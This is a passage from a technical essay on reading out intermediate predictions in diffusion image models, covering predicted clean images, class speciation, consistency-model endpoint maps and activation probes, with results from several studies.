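The factor σ/α is largest at early steps, so on the three datasets where the average predicted noise grows with the noise level, the average predicted image differs most from the average clean image at the start of generation. On both sets of human faces, the average predicted noise looked like a face, so the two average images differ by a faint face.

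Pang and colleagues then subtracted the average from the network's output at each noise level. The constant b_l in the tuned lens makes a similar correction at each layer. On CIFAR-10, this improved the FID from 3.89 to 3.32 in one setting with 20 network evaluations, so the error was large enough to affect the finished images. But with the same sampler and only 10 evaluations, the FID worsened from 23.96 to 53.50. The correction also needs a good estimate of the average. With 500 training images the FID was 55.38, and the full benefit required about 20,000. Some of the bias comes from the training set, because even a perfect fit to a finite set of images gives the wrong average for the wider population.

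Daras and colleagues tested the martingale property in trained networks by comparing the prediction at one noise level with the average of later predictions from the same state, on AFHQ, CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. The two differed, but less so when training included a penalty for the difference. The penalty also improved the FID slightly, from 1.82 to 1.77 for a CIFAR-10 model that generates images by category, but training took about one and a half times as long. They attribute the difference to small errors that carry the sampler into states that training didn't cover, where the network makes larger errors.

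These measurements show that the averages are inaccurate in unguided networks, but they don't directly measure how large the bias would be in a series of decoded images from a guided text-to-image model.

### Outline before detail

The posterior mean also explains the order in which features appear. For Gaussian data, the prediction starts near the average of the dataset. Wang and Vastola show that each direction of variation then enters it around the point where

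σ = α√λ

A feature appears in the prediction when σ/α falls to about the feature's standard deviation, where the noise has the same variance as the signal scaled by α. Three features with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 therefore appear when σ/α reaches about 10, 1 and 0.1. In natural images, large-scale structure varies more than fine structure, so the outline appears first. In faces, head orientation and skin colour vary more than glasses or hair texture, so they appear earlier.

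In one example, Wang and Vastola run Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat". The predictions first show a generic face-like shape, then blobs where the hat, hair and body will be. A blob above the face later becomes a hat. Wang and Vastola write that it is "reinterpreted", and they are right to use quotation marks, because the apparent change of subject may only be one possible image dropping out of an average. If the noisy state fits both hair and a hat, the average of the two is a blob, and the blob changes when one of them no longer fits.

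The same run looks different depending on what is decoded. When Wang and Vastola decoded the noisy states, a fully formed image seemed to emerge from behind the noise. The decoded differences between neighbouring states looked like a sketch early on and became noisier towards the end. Only the predicted images showed the outline filling with detail.

The Gaussian theory uses only the mean and covariance of the training data, and Wang and Vastola found that it accurately predicts the early phase of sampling in trained models. Raya and Ambrogioni found supporting evidence in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023). They skipped the early part of generation and started from Gaussian noise with a suitable mean and covariance, and image quality hardly changed as long as they started before a critical point. An early x̂0 may therefore contain little more than the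 average image, adjusted along a few broad directions.

A feature can be fixed before it appears in x̂0. In Wang and Vastola's solution, the starting noise fixes every feature of the final image, including those that appear last in the prediction. The sign of the starting noise likewise determines the black-and-white pixel's final colour, even while the prediction is still grey.

### When a run settles on a class

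A single Gaussian has no separate classes, such as cats and dogs, so the theory above can't describe a choice between them. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) study data in two clusters using a cloning test. They complete the same noisy state twice with independent noise and check whether both copies end in the same class. The copies would agree about 53 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.38²) from the pixel's state at σ = 2, barely better than chance, and about 98 percent of the time from the table's state at σ = 0.5.

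For clusters in many dimensions, Biroli and colleagues find that the change happens around a particular moment, which they call speciation. It comes when

α²Λ = 1

where Λ is the largest variance of the data along any direction. Noise has a variance close to 1 at such levels, so this is the same condition as Wang and Vastola's for the direction with the most variation. The class is settled at about the time when the difference between the classes becomes visible in x̂0.

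Speciation can come very early. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 values, and Λ grows roughly in proportion to the number of values if the classes differ a little everywhere. If Λ equals 12,288, the condition gives α = 1/111. Noise then outweighs the image about 111 to 1 in each pixel, but thousands of pixels together still distinguish the classes. Biroli and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN confirm their predictions. The theory assumes a perfectly trained network and the limit of very many dimensions.

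The pixel example also has a critical point, at σ = 1. Above it, x̂0 is always nearer to zero than the state is, so the sampler pulls every state towards zero. Below it, states close to zero move away from it. The table shows this as a fall from 1.00 to 0.59 followed by a rise. A state doesn't move when x = tanh(x/σ²), or u = κ tanh(u) with u = x/σ² and κ = 1/σ². *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) discusses an analysis by Albrychiewicz and others that derives an equation of the same form, with the transition at κ = 1. In a deterministic run, the starting noise has already fixed the colour, so it isn't chosen at this point.

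*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) uses a definition that works for both kinds of sampler. If you add a little noise to pictures of brown cats and then denoise them, you get brown cats back. With more noise, you get cats of any colour, and with more still, the results can be anything. The window for "cat" is the middle range of noise levels, where the results are cats but not especially brown ones. If a noisy state in this range came from a cat, its ideal x̂0 is an average over cats of many colours.

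Li and Chen prove bounds on these windows for data made up of single-peaked clusters, again assuming a perfectly trained network. The window starts at a noise level that depends on the logarithm of the largest distance from the starting group to other cats, and ends at one that depends on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and everything else. A window exists if cats are closer to one another than to other things. Li and Chen also show that, for clusters nested inside clusters, sampling is a series of discrete choices, from broad groups to narrow ones.

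Experiments on natural images also find a transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) took 344 images, noised and denoised each one 128 times, and compared the results using CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. The changes were most strongly correlated when the noising went about 60 to 70 percent of the way, which the study identifies with the change of class. In a generation run on the same schedule, that point is 30 to 40 percent of the way from noise to image.

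Some low-level details are settled before the image's meaning, though. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) found that when an image is noised and then denoised, some of its low-level features survive even if there was enough noise to change its class. Those features must therefore be present in the noisy state before the class is settled. This fits an order by variance, since background colour can vary more across a dataset than the features that distinguish two animals.

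Similar thresholds occur when the data are discrete. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a speciation time that again grows with the logarithm of Λ. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends the theory of critical windows to language models and drops the assumptions about the shape of the data. These windows occur as the model generates successive tokens, and they often coincide with failures on mathematics and reasoning problems. The logit lens follows the layers behind a single token, so it would have to be run on many successive tokens to show a critical window.

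## Can a readout be trained to show where the sampler will end?

A network can learn to map a noisy state directly to the image at the end of the run, and some fast image generators work this way. Like the tuned lens, this network can learn from the output of the model being studied. But it is large and can do the remaining computation itself, so a sharp image from an early step is weak evidence of what the diffusion model has computed by then.

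### Choosing the target

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, while the denoiser learns from real images, so x̂0 estimates an average over the data. A closer counterpart of the tuned lens would be a readout trained on noisy states from a frozen denoiser's sampling runs to predict where each state ends up.

A readout can be trained to show where the sampler will end only if the sampler is deterministic. If the sampler adds fresh noise as it runs, one noisy state can lead to many finished images, and a readout trained on them with squared error would return their average. For an ideal denoiser, that average is x̂0, which the denoiser already predicts.

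The direct approach is to run the sampler to the end many times and train a network on the results. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* describes how Luhman and Luhman did this for the starting noise. Their student, a network with the same architecture as the denoiser, learned to turn noise into the finished image in one pass. Each training example required a complete sampling run, so they had to generate the examples in advance. Their student works only on the starting noise, whereas a lens has to work at every noise level.

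### Consistency models

Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, train a map for all noise levels without completing any runs. They use the fact that all states along one deterministic run share an endpoint. If x_t and x_s are two such states, the map f must satisfy the self-consistency condition

f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s)

A map f that always returned the same grey image would also satisfy the self-consistency requirement. A boundary condition rules this out by requiring f to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level, where the image is practically finished. Song and colleagues enforce this by mixing the network's output with a copy of its input, in proportions that leave only the copy at the lowest noise level.

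Training, which they call consistency distillation, repeats three operations:

1. Add noise to a real image to get x_t.
2. Let the frozen diffusion model, the teacher, take one deterministic step from x_t to a slightly less noisy state x_s.
3. Apply the student f to both states and adjust its weights to bring the first output closer to the second.

The loss is

L = average of w d( f(x_t, t), f⁻(x_s, s) )

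Here d measures the distance between two images, and w weights the noise levels. The function f⁻ is a copy of the student whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Training treats the output of f⁻ as fixed, as the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) makes explicit in its version of the formula. The noisier state's output therefore moves towards the cleaner state's output, and correct outputs spread from the lowest noise level to higher ones.

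Song and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, the student's output matches the teacher's endpoint, up to an error that shrinks with the step size. The proof assumes a reasonably accurate solver and a limit on how fast the student's output can change with its input. The teacher's endpoint may itself contain errors, and the student would reproduce them.

In practice the loss doesn't reach zero. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the student reached an FID of 3.55 in one pass, compared with 2.04 for a diffusion model of the same type as its teacher, which used 35 network evaluations. On pictures of cats, the figures were 11.0 for one pass and 6.69 for 79 evaluations. A readout needs to match the endpoint of its own run, and FID doesn't measure how closely it does.

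*Learning the integral of a diffusion model* (2026), a later post on the blog that published *The paradox of diffusion distillation*, treats consistency models as a special case of flow maps. A flow map takes a noisy state and a target noise level, and returns the state the run will reach at that level. Setting the target to zero gives the endpoint. As the target approaches the current level, the map reduces to the denoiser's current direction, from which x̂0 can be computed. One flow map could therefore show both the average (x̂0) and the endpoint for the same noisy state. The two are the same if the rest of the path is straight, so any difference between them comes from the path's curvature.

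Guidance complicates the training. The post explains that the teacher usually runs with guidance, and the student learns to imitate the guided result. The guidance strength can be fixed, or it can vary and be given to the student as an extra input. A student trained on an unguided teacher would predict the endpoint of a different run from the guided one the user is watching.

### How far the parallel with the tuned lens holds

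The tuned lens and consistency distillation both freeze a model and train something else to predict its output. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens's training objective as a distillation loss. The tuned lens compares each translator's prediction directly with the model's final output, while consistency distillation compares the student's outputs at neighbouring noise levels. A student's error at a low noise level can therefore spread to all the higher ones.

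The tuned lens needs one translator per layer, but a consistency model can use one network for all noise levels, because noisy states share the same coordinates and the network takes the noise level as an input.

The starting points differ more. A translator starts as the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged. Song and colleagues start each distilled student from the teacher's weights, so it can already denoise before it learns to predict endpoints.

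The two methods differ most in their input. The tuned lens decodes a hidden vector that earlier layers of the model have computed, while a consistency model takes the noisy state and never receives the teacher's activations. A consistency model can produce a finished picture even from the state at the start of a run, which is a random draw made before the teacher has computed anything.

Song and colleagues also trained consistency models from scratch on real images. These models and a separately trained diffusion model produced images with "significant structural similarity" when given the same starting noise. A network can thus roughly predict where a diffusion model will end without having learned from that model, so a student's correct prediction is weak evidence that it has learned anything specific to its teacher.

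### The black-and-white pixel again

In the example of the pixel that ends at −1 or 1, the deterministic sampler takes every positive state to white, so an ideal endpoint map would show 1 for the state 1.00 at σ = 2. The predicted clean pixel x̂0 is 0.245 at that state and changes to 0.553 in the next step, so it fails the self-consistency condition. Its loss, measured as squared distance, is about 0.095, while the ideal map's loss is zero.

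The table also includes a weaker readout that is closer to the tuned lens. At each noise level, this readout is the affine map of the noisy state that predicts the endpoints with the least squared error. Its constant term is zero because black and white are equally likely, so the map just multiplies the state by a factor that rises from 0.36 at σ = 2 to 0.94 at σ = 0.25.

| σ | Noisy state | Predicted clean pixel | Affine endpoint map | Ideal endpoint map |
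|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.245 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.553 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.982 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.000 | 0.74 | 1 |

The affine map is trained on the right target but can't represent the sudden change from black to white at zero. After the first row it does worse than x̂0, which is computed by a full denoiser. A trained consistency model would come much closer to the last column, though it would probably still show grey for states very near zero, because a network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope.

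### A decoder that does the computation itself

The last column contains the same answer in every row, which illustrates the problem with an ideal endpoint map. Self-consistency requires the map to produce the same picture at every step, so a row of these pictures would show no progress. The map would only finish the run faster, which is uninformative when the sampler is deterministic. Any changes in the pictures between steps would come from the student's errors.

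The tuned lens has a constant target too, since every layer's translator is trained to match the same final output. Its readings change from layer to layer because an affine map can't reproduce the nonlinear computation of the layers it skips. If the right token appears at layer 20, the information must already be in a form that an affine map can extract.

A distilled student has no such restriction. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* points out that a whole sampling run amounts to one very deep network whose layers share weights, and distillation compresses it into a single pass. When the student produces a sharp dog from an early noisy state, the dog may have been easy to extract from that state, or the student may have performed the computation of the remaining steps. The image would look the same in both cases. Similarly, one could train a large network to predict GPT-2's final output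 from the vector after layer 8. If it succeeded, few people would conclude that GPT-2 had already computed the answer by layer 8.

The training loss can also hide uncertainty in early pictures. Under squared error, a student would blur a detail it can't predict. Song and colleagues got their best results with LPIPS, a distance designed to match how similar two images look to people. According to *The paradox of diffusion distillation*, developers use such losses partly to prevent blur, and some add a discriminator, a second network that penalises unrealistic images. Because these methods discourage blur, the student may make up a sharp detail that it can't predict.

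Controls can catch some of these problems. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) tests a decoder, a language model that answers questions about a denoiser's activations. Its controls withhold the activations or replace them with those from another image. If the answers remain good, the decoder must be guessing. But these controls only test whether the decoder uses its input, and don't measure how much it computes from that input. A consistency model would pass easily, because a different noisy state gives a different picture.

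Restricting the decoder would address the objection more directly. One could train endpoint maps of increasing size, starting with an affine map, and record how large a map has to be before a given feature appears. For Gaussian data, an affine map would be exact, because in Wang and Vastola's solution the endpoint is the noisy state after a fixed shift and a fixed scaling along each main direction of variation. Real images aren't Gaussian, but Wang and Vastola's theory describes the early phase of sampling well, so an affine map might recover some of the broad layout. Success would be better evidence than a sharp picture from a full-size student.

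### Distilled models and lost diversity

Gandikota and Bau ran the most relevant experiments, although they wanted to explain why distilled models produce such similar images, not to build a lens. They compared SDXL with four distilled versions. SDXL-LCM is a latent consistency model, so it learns endpoints in roughly the way described above. SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning use discriminators in training. SDXL-DMD2 learns to match the overall distribution of the teacher's images and doesn't have to reproduce the endpoint of each run.

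The distilled models seem to keep much of the teacher's way of representing concepts. Gandikota and Bau trained small add-ons to SDXL's weights that control an attribute such as age, then applied them to the distilled models without retraining. They measured the change in CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches a description. The age control raised the score by 20.4 percent on SDXL and by 17.8 to 27.1 percent on the distilled models. For smiles, the increases were 19.7 percent on SDXL and 14.0 to 33.5 percent on the distilled models. They also moved controls from distilled models back to SDXL, but left out SDXL-LCM because they had trouble training add-ons on it. These results don't show that an image forms at the same pace in the teacher and the distilled models.

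x̂0 shows the final layout after one step in the distilled models, but only after about 30 percent of the steps in SDXL. This is partly to be expected, since a model that has to finish in a few steps can't use many of them on the layout. Each x̂0 also came from its own model's run, so the sharp early pictures from the distilled models don't show where SDXL would have ended.

Gandikota and Bau suspected that settling the layout so early reduced diversity. To test this, they ran the first step with SDXL and the other three with a distilled model, SDXL-DMD. For each of five prompts, they generated 100 images and measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between pairs, using DreamSim. They also computed the FID against 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

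| | SDXL, 50 steps | Distilled, 4 steps | SDXL first, then distilled, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.337 | 0.264 | 0.350 |
| FID (lower is better) | 12.74 | 15.52 | 10.79 |
| Seconds per image | 9.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Replacing one step restored the lost diversity, which is good evidence that the distilled model's first step caused much of the loss. Skipping that step also increased diversity and improved the FID to 10.12, though the images matched their prompts slightly less well. The claim that the hybrid is more diverse than SDXL itself is weaker, because this was true for only three of the five prompts. SDXL was more diverse on "sunset beach" and "person". Diversity was also highest when SDXL's step used a guidance setting near zero, so part of the gain may come from weaker guidance.

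The diversity figures also show that using SDXL-DMD as a lens on SDXL would give wrong endpoints for at least some runs. Its images are less varied than SDXL's, but they would be just as varied if it took every starting noise to the same image as SDXL does. This difference is unsurprising for a method that matches distributions. SDXL-LCM would be a fairer test, but the diversity comparison doesn't include it.

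The hybrid is close to an endpoint readout, because a distilled model finishes the image from one of SDXL's noisy states. But Gandikota and Bau measured only the diversity and quality of the final images, not whether each one matched what SDXL would have produced from the same state.

### An untested readout

A brief literature search found no study that uses a distilled endpoint map expressly as an interpretability readout. *DreamReader* (2026) collects interpretability methods for text-to-image models and adds three new ones, but these steer the model or map components between models. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) comes closer with V-LENS, which turns the hidden states of a combined text and image model into pictures using the model's own image generator. V-LENS is also a powerful decoder, but it doesn't learn to predict where a denoising run will end.

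The parallel between consistency models and the tuned lens is therefore an argument rather than an experimental finding. A basic test would be to distil a consistency model from a frozen denoiser at a fixed guidance strength, give it noisy states from the denoiser's own runs, and compare each of its outputs with the final image from the same run. Repeating the test with smaller consistency models would help show how much of the prediction is easy to extract from the noisy state and how much the model has to compute.

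## What does the model already encode that the early image does not show?

Three studies of Stable Diffusion models found that the denoising network's activations already encode the rough layout of the finished picture, and some of its content, at steps where the predicted clean image is still a blur. None of the studies trained a comparable model to extract this information from the predicted images, so they don't show whether the blur also contains it in a form that people can't see.

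A feature of the finished image can be visible, readable or settled at a given step. It is visible if a person can see it in the picture decoded at that step. It is readable if a trained decoder can extract it from the model's internal state. It is settled if the rest of the run would still produce it after a disturbance, such as fresh noise or an edit to the activations. The definition of settled has to include a disturbance because an undisturbed deterministic run fixes every feature from the start. For example, a dog's position can be readable at a step when no dog is visible and an edit could still change that position.

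### Settled features in a noisy face

The earliest evidence comes from a 2020 experiment in which Ho and colleagues completed the same noisy face several times, with fresh noise each time. The noisy state had already determined the features that the completions shared, and even a very noisy state determined the large-scale features.

The shared state can determine features of the final image that are barely visible in it. Under the paper's noise schedule, the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96 halfway through the 1,000 levels, so the state looks mostly like static.

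The test doesn't show where in the network the shared features come from, or whether anything other than the sampler could read them. It also needs a baseline, because the model was trained only on celebrity portraits and any two of its images have a lot in common. Agreement between completions is evidence about the noisy state only if it exceeds the agreement between unrelated samples. The cloning test of Biroli and colleagues makes that comparison easier, since one can calculate how often two unrelated samples would fall into the same class.

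### Depth and objects by the fifth step

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked inside Stable Diffusion v1.4 to see whether it represents the geometry of a scene, even though it was trained without depth information.

They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 steps, and labelled them with two existing vision models. TRACER marks the pixels of the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimates how near each pixel is to the viewer. They discarded offensive and corrupted images, images without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and images in which TRACER found no object. They trained their probes on 246 of the remaining 617 images and tested them on the other 371.

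Each probe is a single matrix W. A self-attention layer, in which every position of the picture gathers information from all the others, produces a grid of vectors. If a is the vector at one position, the probe computes

scores = W a

and labels the position "object" or "background", whichever scores higher. For depth, the probe outputs one number instead of two. Because it handles every position separately and does nothing nonlinear, a probe like this can only find information that the layer has already made nearly explicit. Chen and colleagues trained a separate one for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps.

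They scored the predicted object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap. The depth score is an average error, so lower is better.

| Probe reads | Object mask, step 5 | Object mask, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
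| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best result) | not given | 0.30 | not given | 0.95 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first five steps. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, while TRACER detected nothing in the picture decoded at that step. In another, the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but MiDaS failed on the decoded pictures until step 11.

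The decoded pictures in these comparisons came from the noisy latents, though, and the predicted clean latents would have shown more. TRACER and MiDaS were also trained on ordinary images. The probe on the image decoder is a fairer control, since Chen and colleagues trained it on the same labels, but the decoder's layers also processed the noisy latent. The values of 0.84 and 0.15 at step 5 therefore come from a network built to handle noise and one that was not.

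The control with random weights shows that a probe can't find good masks in any large set of numbers. It doesn't show how well a fixed guess would do, such as the same blob in the middle of every picture. That guess might well beat 0.30, because the objects are large, but it is unlikely to reach 0.84. When Chen and colleagues shifted the masks by about 100 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the shifted masks still overlapped the originals with a median Dice coefficient of 0.46.

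To find out whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues edited the activations, much as Belrose and colleagues did to test the tuned lens. They shifted an object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. Then they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, and let the run continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They used five shifts for each test image, which gave about 1,850 edited images. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the object in the edited image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited image. Similar edits to the depth map reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

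The object edits covered the first five steps, and the depth edits covered only the first three. Extending them to more steps made almost no difference, and edits that began later couldn't effectively move the object. So the object's position was readable by about step 2 in the clearest examples and settled soon after step 5.

In a few hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues also added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther away. The finished images then contained a second object, sometimes blurred or smaller, as a distant object would be.

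### Layout in the first run of the network

Unlike a probe, which finds only what the researcher has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into recurring components that the researcher names afterwards. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) applied this method to Stable Diffusion v1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps.

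Their autoencoder turns a vector a of 1,280 numbers into a vector z of 5,120 numbers and then tries to restore a:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (a − b)))

â = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest, with k set to 10 or 20. Each vector is therefore approximated by a sum of at most 20 directions, the columns of W_dec, plus the constant b. Tinaz and colleagues call these directions concept vectors. They used 200,000 prompts to train separate autoencoders for three blocks of the network at each of the three steps. For the middle block at the first step, the version with k = 20 reproduced 63 percent of the variance in the activations, so a description in terms of these concepts leaves out the other 37 percent.

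To name the concepts, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 more prompts and had existing vision models outline and name the objects in them. They gave a concept an object's name if the region where the concept was active and the region the object occupied had an IoU above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

They then used the named concepts to predict layouts for 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the positions where the active concepts had names close in meaning to that noun. They compared these positions with the object's outline in the finished image, as drawn by vision models. At the first step, the middle block gave an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the clean image predicted in the same run of the network contained no visual clue to the final scene. Accuracy rose by the middle step and then levelled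 off, in part because the vision models' outlines were imperfect.

For a single mask, an IoU of 0.26 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 2 × 0.26 / 1.26 = 0.41, about half of what Chen and colleagues reached at step 5. The middle block's grid has only 8 by 8 positions, which limits how well any prediction can fit. More importantly, Tinaz and colleagues give neither a chance baseline nor one based on the prompt alone. A mask covering the whole picture would score 0.26 for anything that fills 26 percent of the frame. The method also gets the nouns from the prompt, and the test leaves out nouns that the vision models didn't find in the finished image. The method therefore only has to locate each thing, and some things are usually in the same place, such as sky at the top and grass at the bottom.

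The closest thing to a control is a comparison with activations computed without the prompt. Guidance requires this unprompted run, which receives only random noise at the first step. Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout from its activations, though less accurately than with the prompt. This suggests that the starting noise helps determine the layout and that the network begins to compute it immediately.

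The places where objects usually appear could still explain part of the result. If some concept were always active along the top of the grid, it might be labeled "sky" without responding to the noise. Tinaz and colleagues did find concepts that respond only in particular corners or along edges, regardless of what the picture contains. A better control would compare each predicted mask with a second image generated from the same prompt and different noise. If the IoU stayed near 0.26, the activations would be predicting the typical layout for the prompt rather than the layout of the specific image.

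### Moving objects and changing styles

The interventions are stronger evidence. To move an object, Tinaz and colleagues added its concept vectors to the activations in one quadrant of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. They did this for ten objects and all four quadrants, then checked whether the object's centre ended up in the chosen quadrant, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. To change the style, they added a single concept vector, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position. They counted a style edit as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept.

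| | Early edits | Middle edits | Final edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quadrant | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Style edits that raised the similarity | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Average rise in similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| How much the style edits changed the image (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Early edits cover the first 40 percent of the schedule, middle edits the next 40 percent and final edits the last 20 percent. The paper's text swaps the early and final style results, so the numbers here follow its table.

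Only early edits moved objects reliably. In one example, a middle edit meant to put a book in the top-left quadrant turned a teacup there into a book and left the scene's large book where it was. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in early edits and only 400 in middle ones. Greater strength might not have helped, though, since the middle edits already distorted the picture. Using a different method on the same model, Chen and colleagues also found that late edits couldn't move objects. Together the two studies are good evidence that this model settles its layout well before the middle of a run.

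The results for style are less certain. Middle edits clearly worked best, but any rise in similarity counts as a success, and Tinaz and colleagues don't report how often a random edit would achieve one. Early edits changed the composition of the image without giving it the intended style. Style may not yet be controllable at that stage. The early "cartoon" concept may also have had little to do with cartoons, because each step has its own autoencoder and Tinaz and colleagues had to pick the concept by the similarity of its name to the one from the middle step.

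### Asking a language model about the activations

A sparse autoencoder's concepts are of little use for answering questions such as what someone is holding or how a room is lit. Yamamoto and colleagues answered such questions by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to read activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer denoiser that generates each image in 28 steps.

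One layer of the denoiser produces 1,024 vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A small trained network condenses these into 64 vectors, which take the place of 64 words at the start of the language model's input. The question comes after them, and the language model writes an answer. Yamamoto and colleagues trained one reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs from 500,000 generated images.

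Step 6 is about a fifth of the way through the run, but the state is still very noisy, with a weight of 0.913 on the noise and 0.087 on the image. At step 21, the noise weight is 0.465 and the image weight is 0.535.

Some questions are about things the prompt states, such as what the person is repairing in an image made from the prompt "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell". Others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in an image made from the prompt "capital letter a". The test used 3,000 questions of each kind about 1,000 new images. For comparison, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the same questions and the predicted clean image from the same step to a vision-language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The table gives the accuracies at step 6 in percent.

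| | Stated in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Reader with another image's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model with the predicted clean image | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Reader with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

These scores come from the second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had also written the training questions and might have scored familiar wording higher, but the two judges agreed on more than 90 percent of the reader's answers. The reader also scored higher than the vision-language model at steps 13 and 21, and the gap was particularly large at step 6.

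A reader without activations gets more than a third of the open details right, which means many can be guessed. The filter that removed guessable questions was stricter for details stated in the prompt, which may be why guessing works much worse for those details. Giving the reader the correct activations raises its accuracy on open details by about 31 percentage points.

The reader's accuracy on details stated in the prompt stayed about the same at all three steps, while its accuracy on open details tended to rise. Among the open details, accuracy on placement, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which is consistent with the other studies' finding that layout forms early. Accuracy on textures, exact identities, clothing and colours improved much more. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score at an early step may mean either that the activations lack the information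 or that the reader can't extract it.

They also tried each reader at steps it hadn't been trained for, and its accuracy generally fell with distance from its own step, even for details stated in the prompt. Those details must still be in the activations, because a reader trained at the other step can decode them. The network probably encodes the same content differently at different noise levels. The hidden layers of a denoiser thus seem to have a basis mismatch between steps, although the noisy states don't.

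According to Yamamoto and colleagues, a parallel study by Dahary and others also found substantial information about the final image at early steps, in the vectors that such a model computes for the words of the prompt. The study's reader needed only 150,000 question-answer pairs, although all were about images of a single person.

### An unequal comparison

The reader, trained on 2.5 million examples to interpret activations, scored 23 points higher on open details than an off-the-shelf vision-language model looking at the predicted clean image, x̂0. This gap could arise even if both inputs were equally informative, since the vision-language model had no such practice with half-denoised images. Yamamoto and colleagues report no baseline trained on the blurred pictures, so the gap does not establish that the activations contain information missing from x̂0.

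The reader also learns during training what this generator tends to produce. If it detects from the activations that the prompt asked for a doctor, and has learned that Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually gives doctors a plain background, it can answer a question about the background correctly without having read anything about this image's background. Swapping in another image's activations doesn't test for this, because the other image has a different prompt.

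Yamamoto and colleagues compared the reader with a language model that saw the prompt and with a vision-language model that saw both the prompt and the predicted image. On open details, the reader beat both at every step. This result rules out guesses that any well-informed model could make from the prompt, but not guesses based on what the generator usually produces, because neither of the other models had trained on the generator's images. One could test for such guesses by generating two images from the same prompt with different noise and swapping their activations. If the reader's answers followed the activations, it would be reading details of the individual image.

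### Steering with the reader

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether the reader had learned anything that matters for the finished image. They trained small add-ons to the denoiser's weights so that the reader, given the activations at step 6, would be more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "Pencil" rather than "Photography" for the question about the medium. If the reader relied on meaningless patterns, the add-ons would learn to produce those patterns, and the finished images wouldn't look like pencil sketches.

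They did this for eight attributes, including four drawing and painting styles, rain and golden evening light. They tested each add-on on 32 new prompts and used the strongest results within a limit on how much the image could change. At the tightest limit, the success rate was 0.406 with the activation reader and 0.164 with the vision-language model in its place. At the loosest limit, the rates were 0.812 and 0.312.

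So the reader responds to something in the activations that carries through to the finished image. However, the comparison with the vision-language model has the same weakness as before. For ink drawings, anime and pencil sketches, that model succeeded at most 3 percent of the time at any limit, perhaps because it had never learned to tell such styles apart in blurry images. Good steering also doesn't require good reading. Concept Sliders, a method that trains its add-ons on pairs of text prompts without using a reader, reached 0.168 at the tightest limit but 0.758 at the loosest. The add-ons also act at all 28 steps, so their success doesn't show that the style was settled at step 6.

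In another experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues used the reader to find which parts of the denoiser matter for a given attribute. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door, and generated both images from the same noise. Using gradients, they estimated how much each of 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, moved the reader from one answer to the other at step 6. They then regenerated one image, copying in the top components' outputs from the other run at every step, and checked whether the attribute changed.

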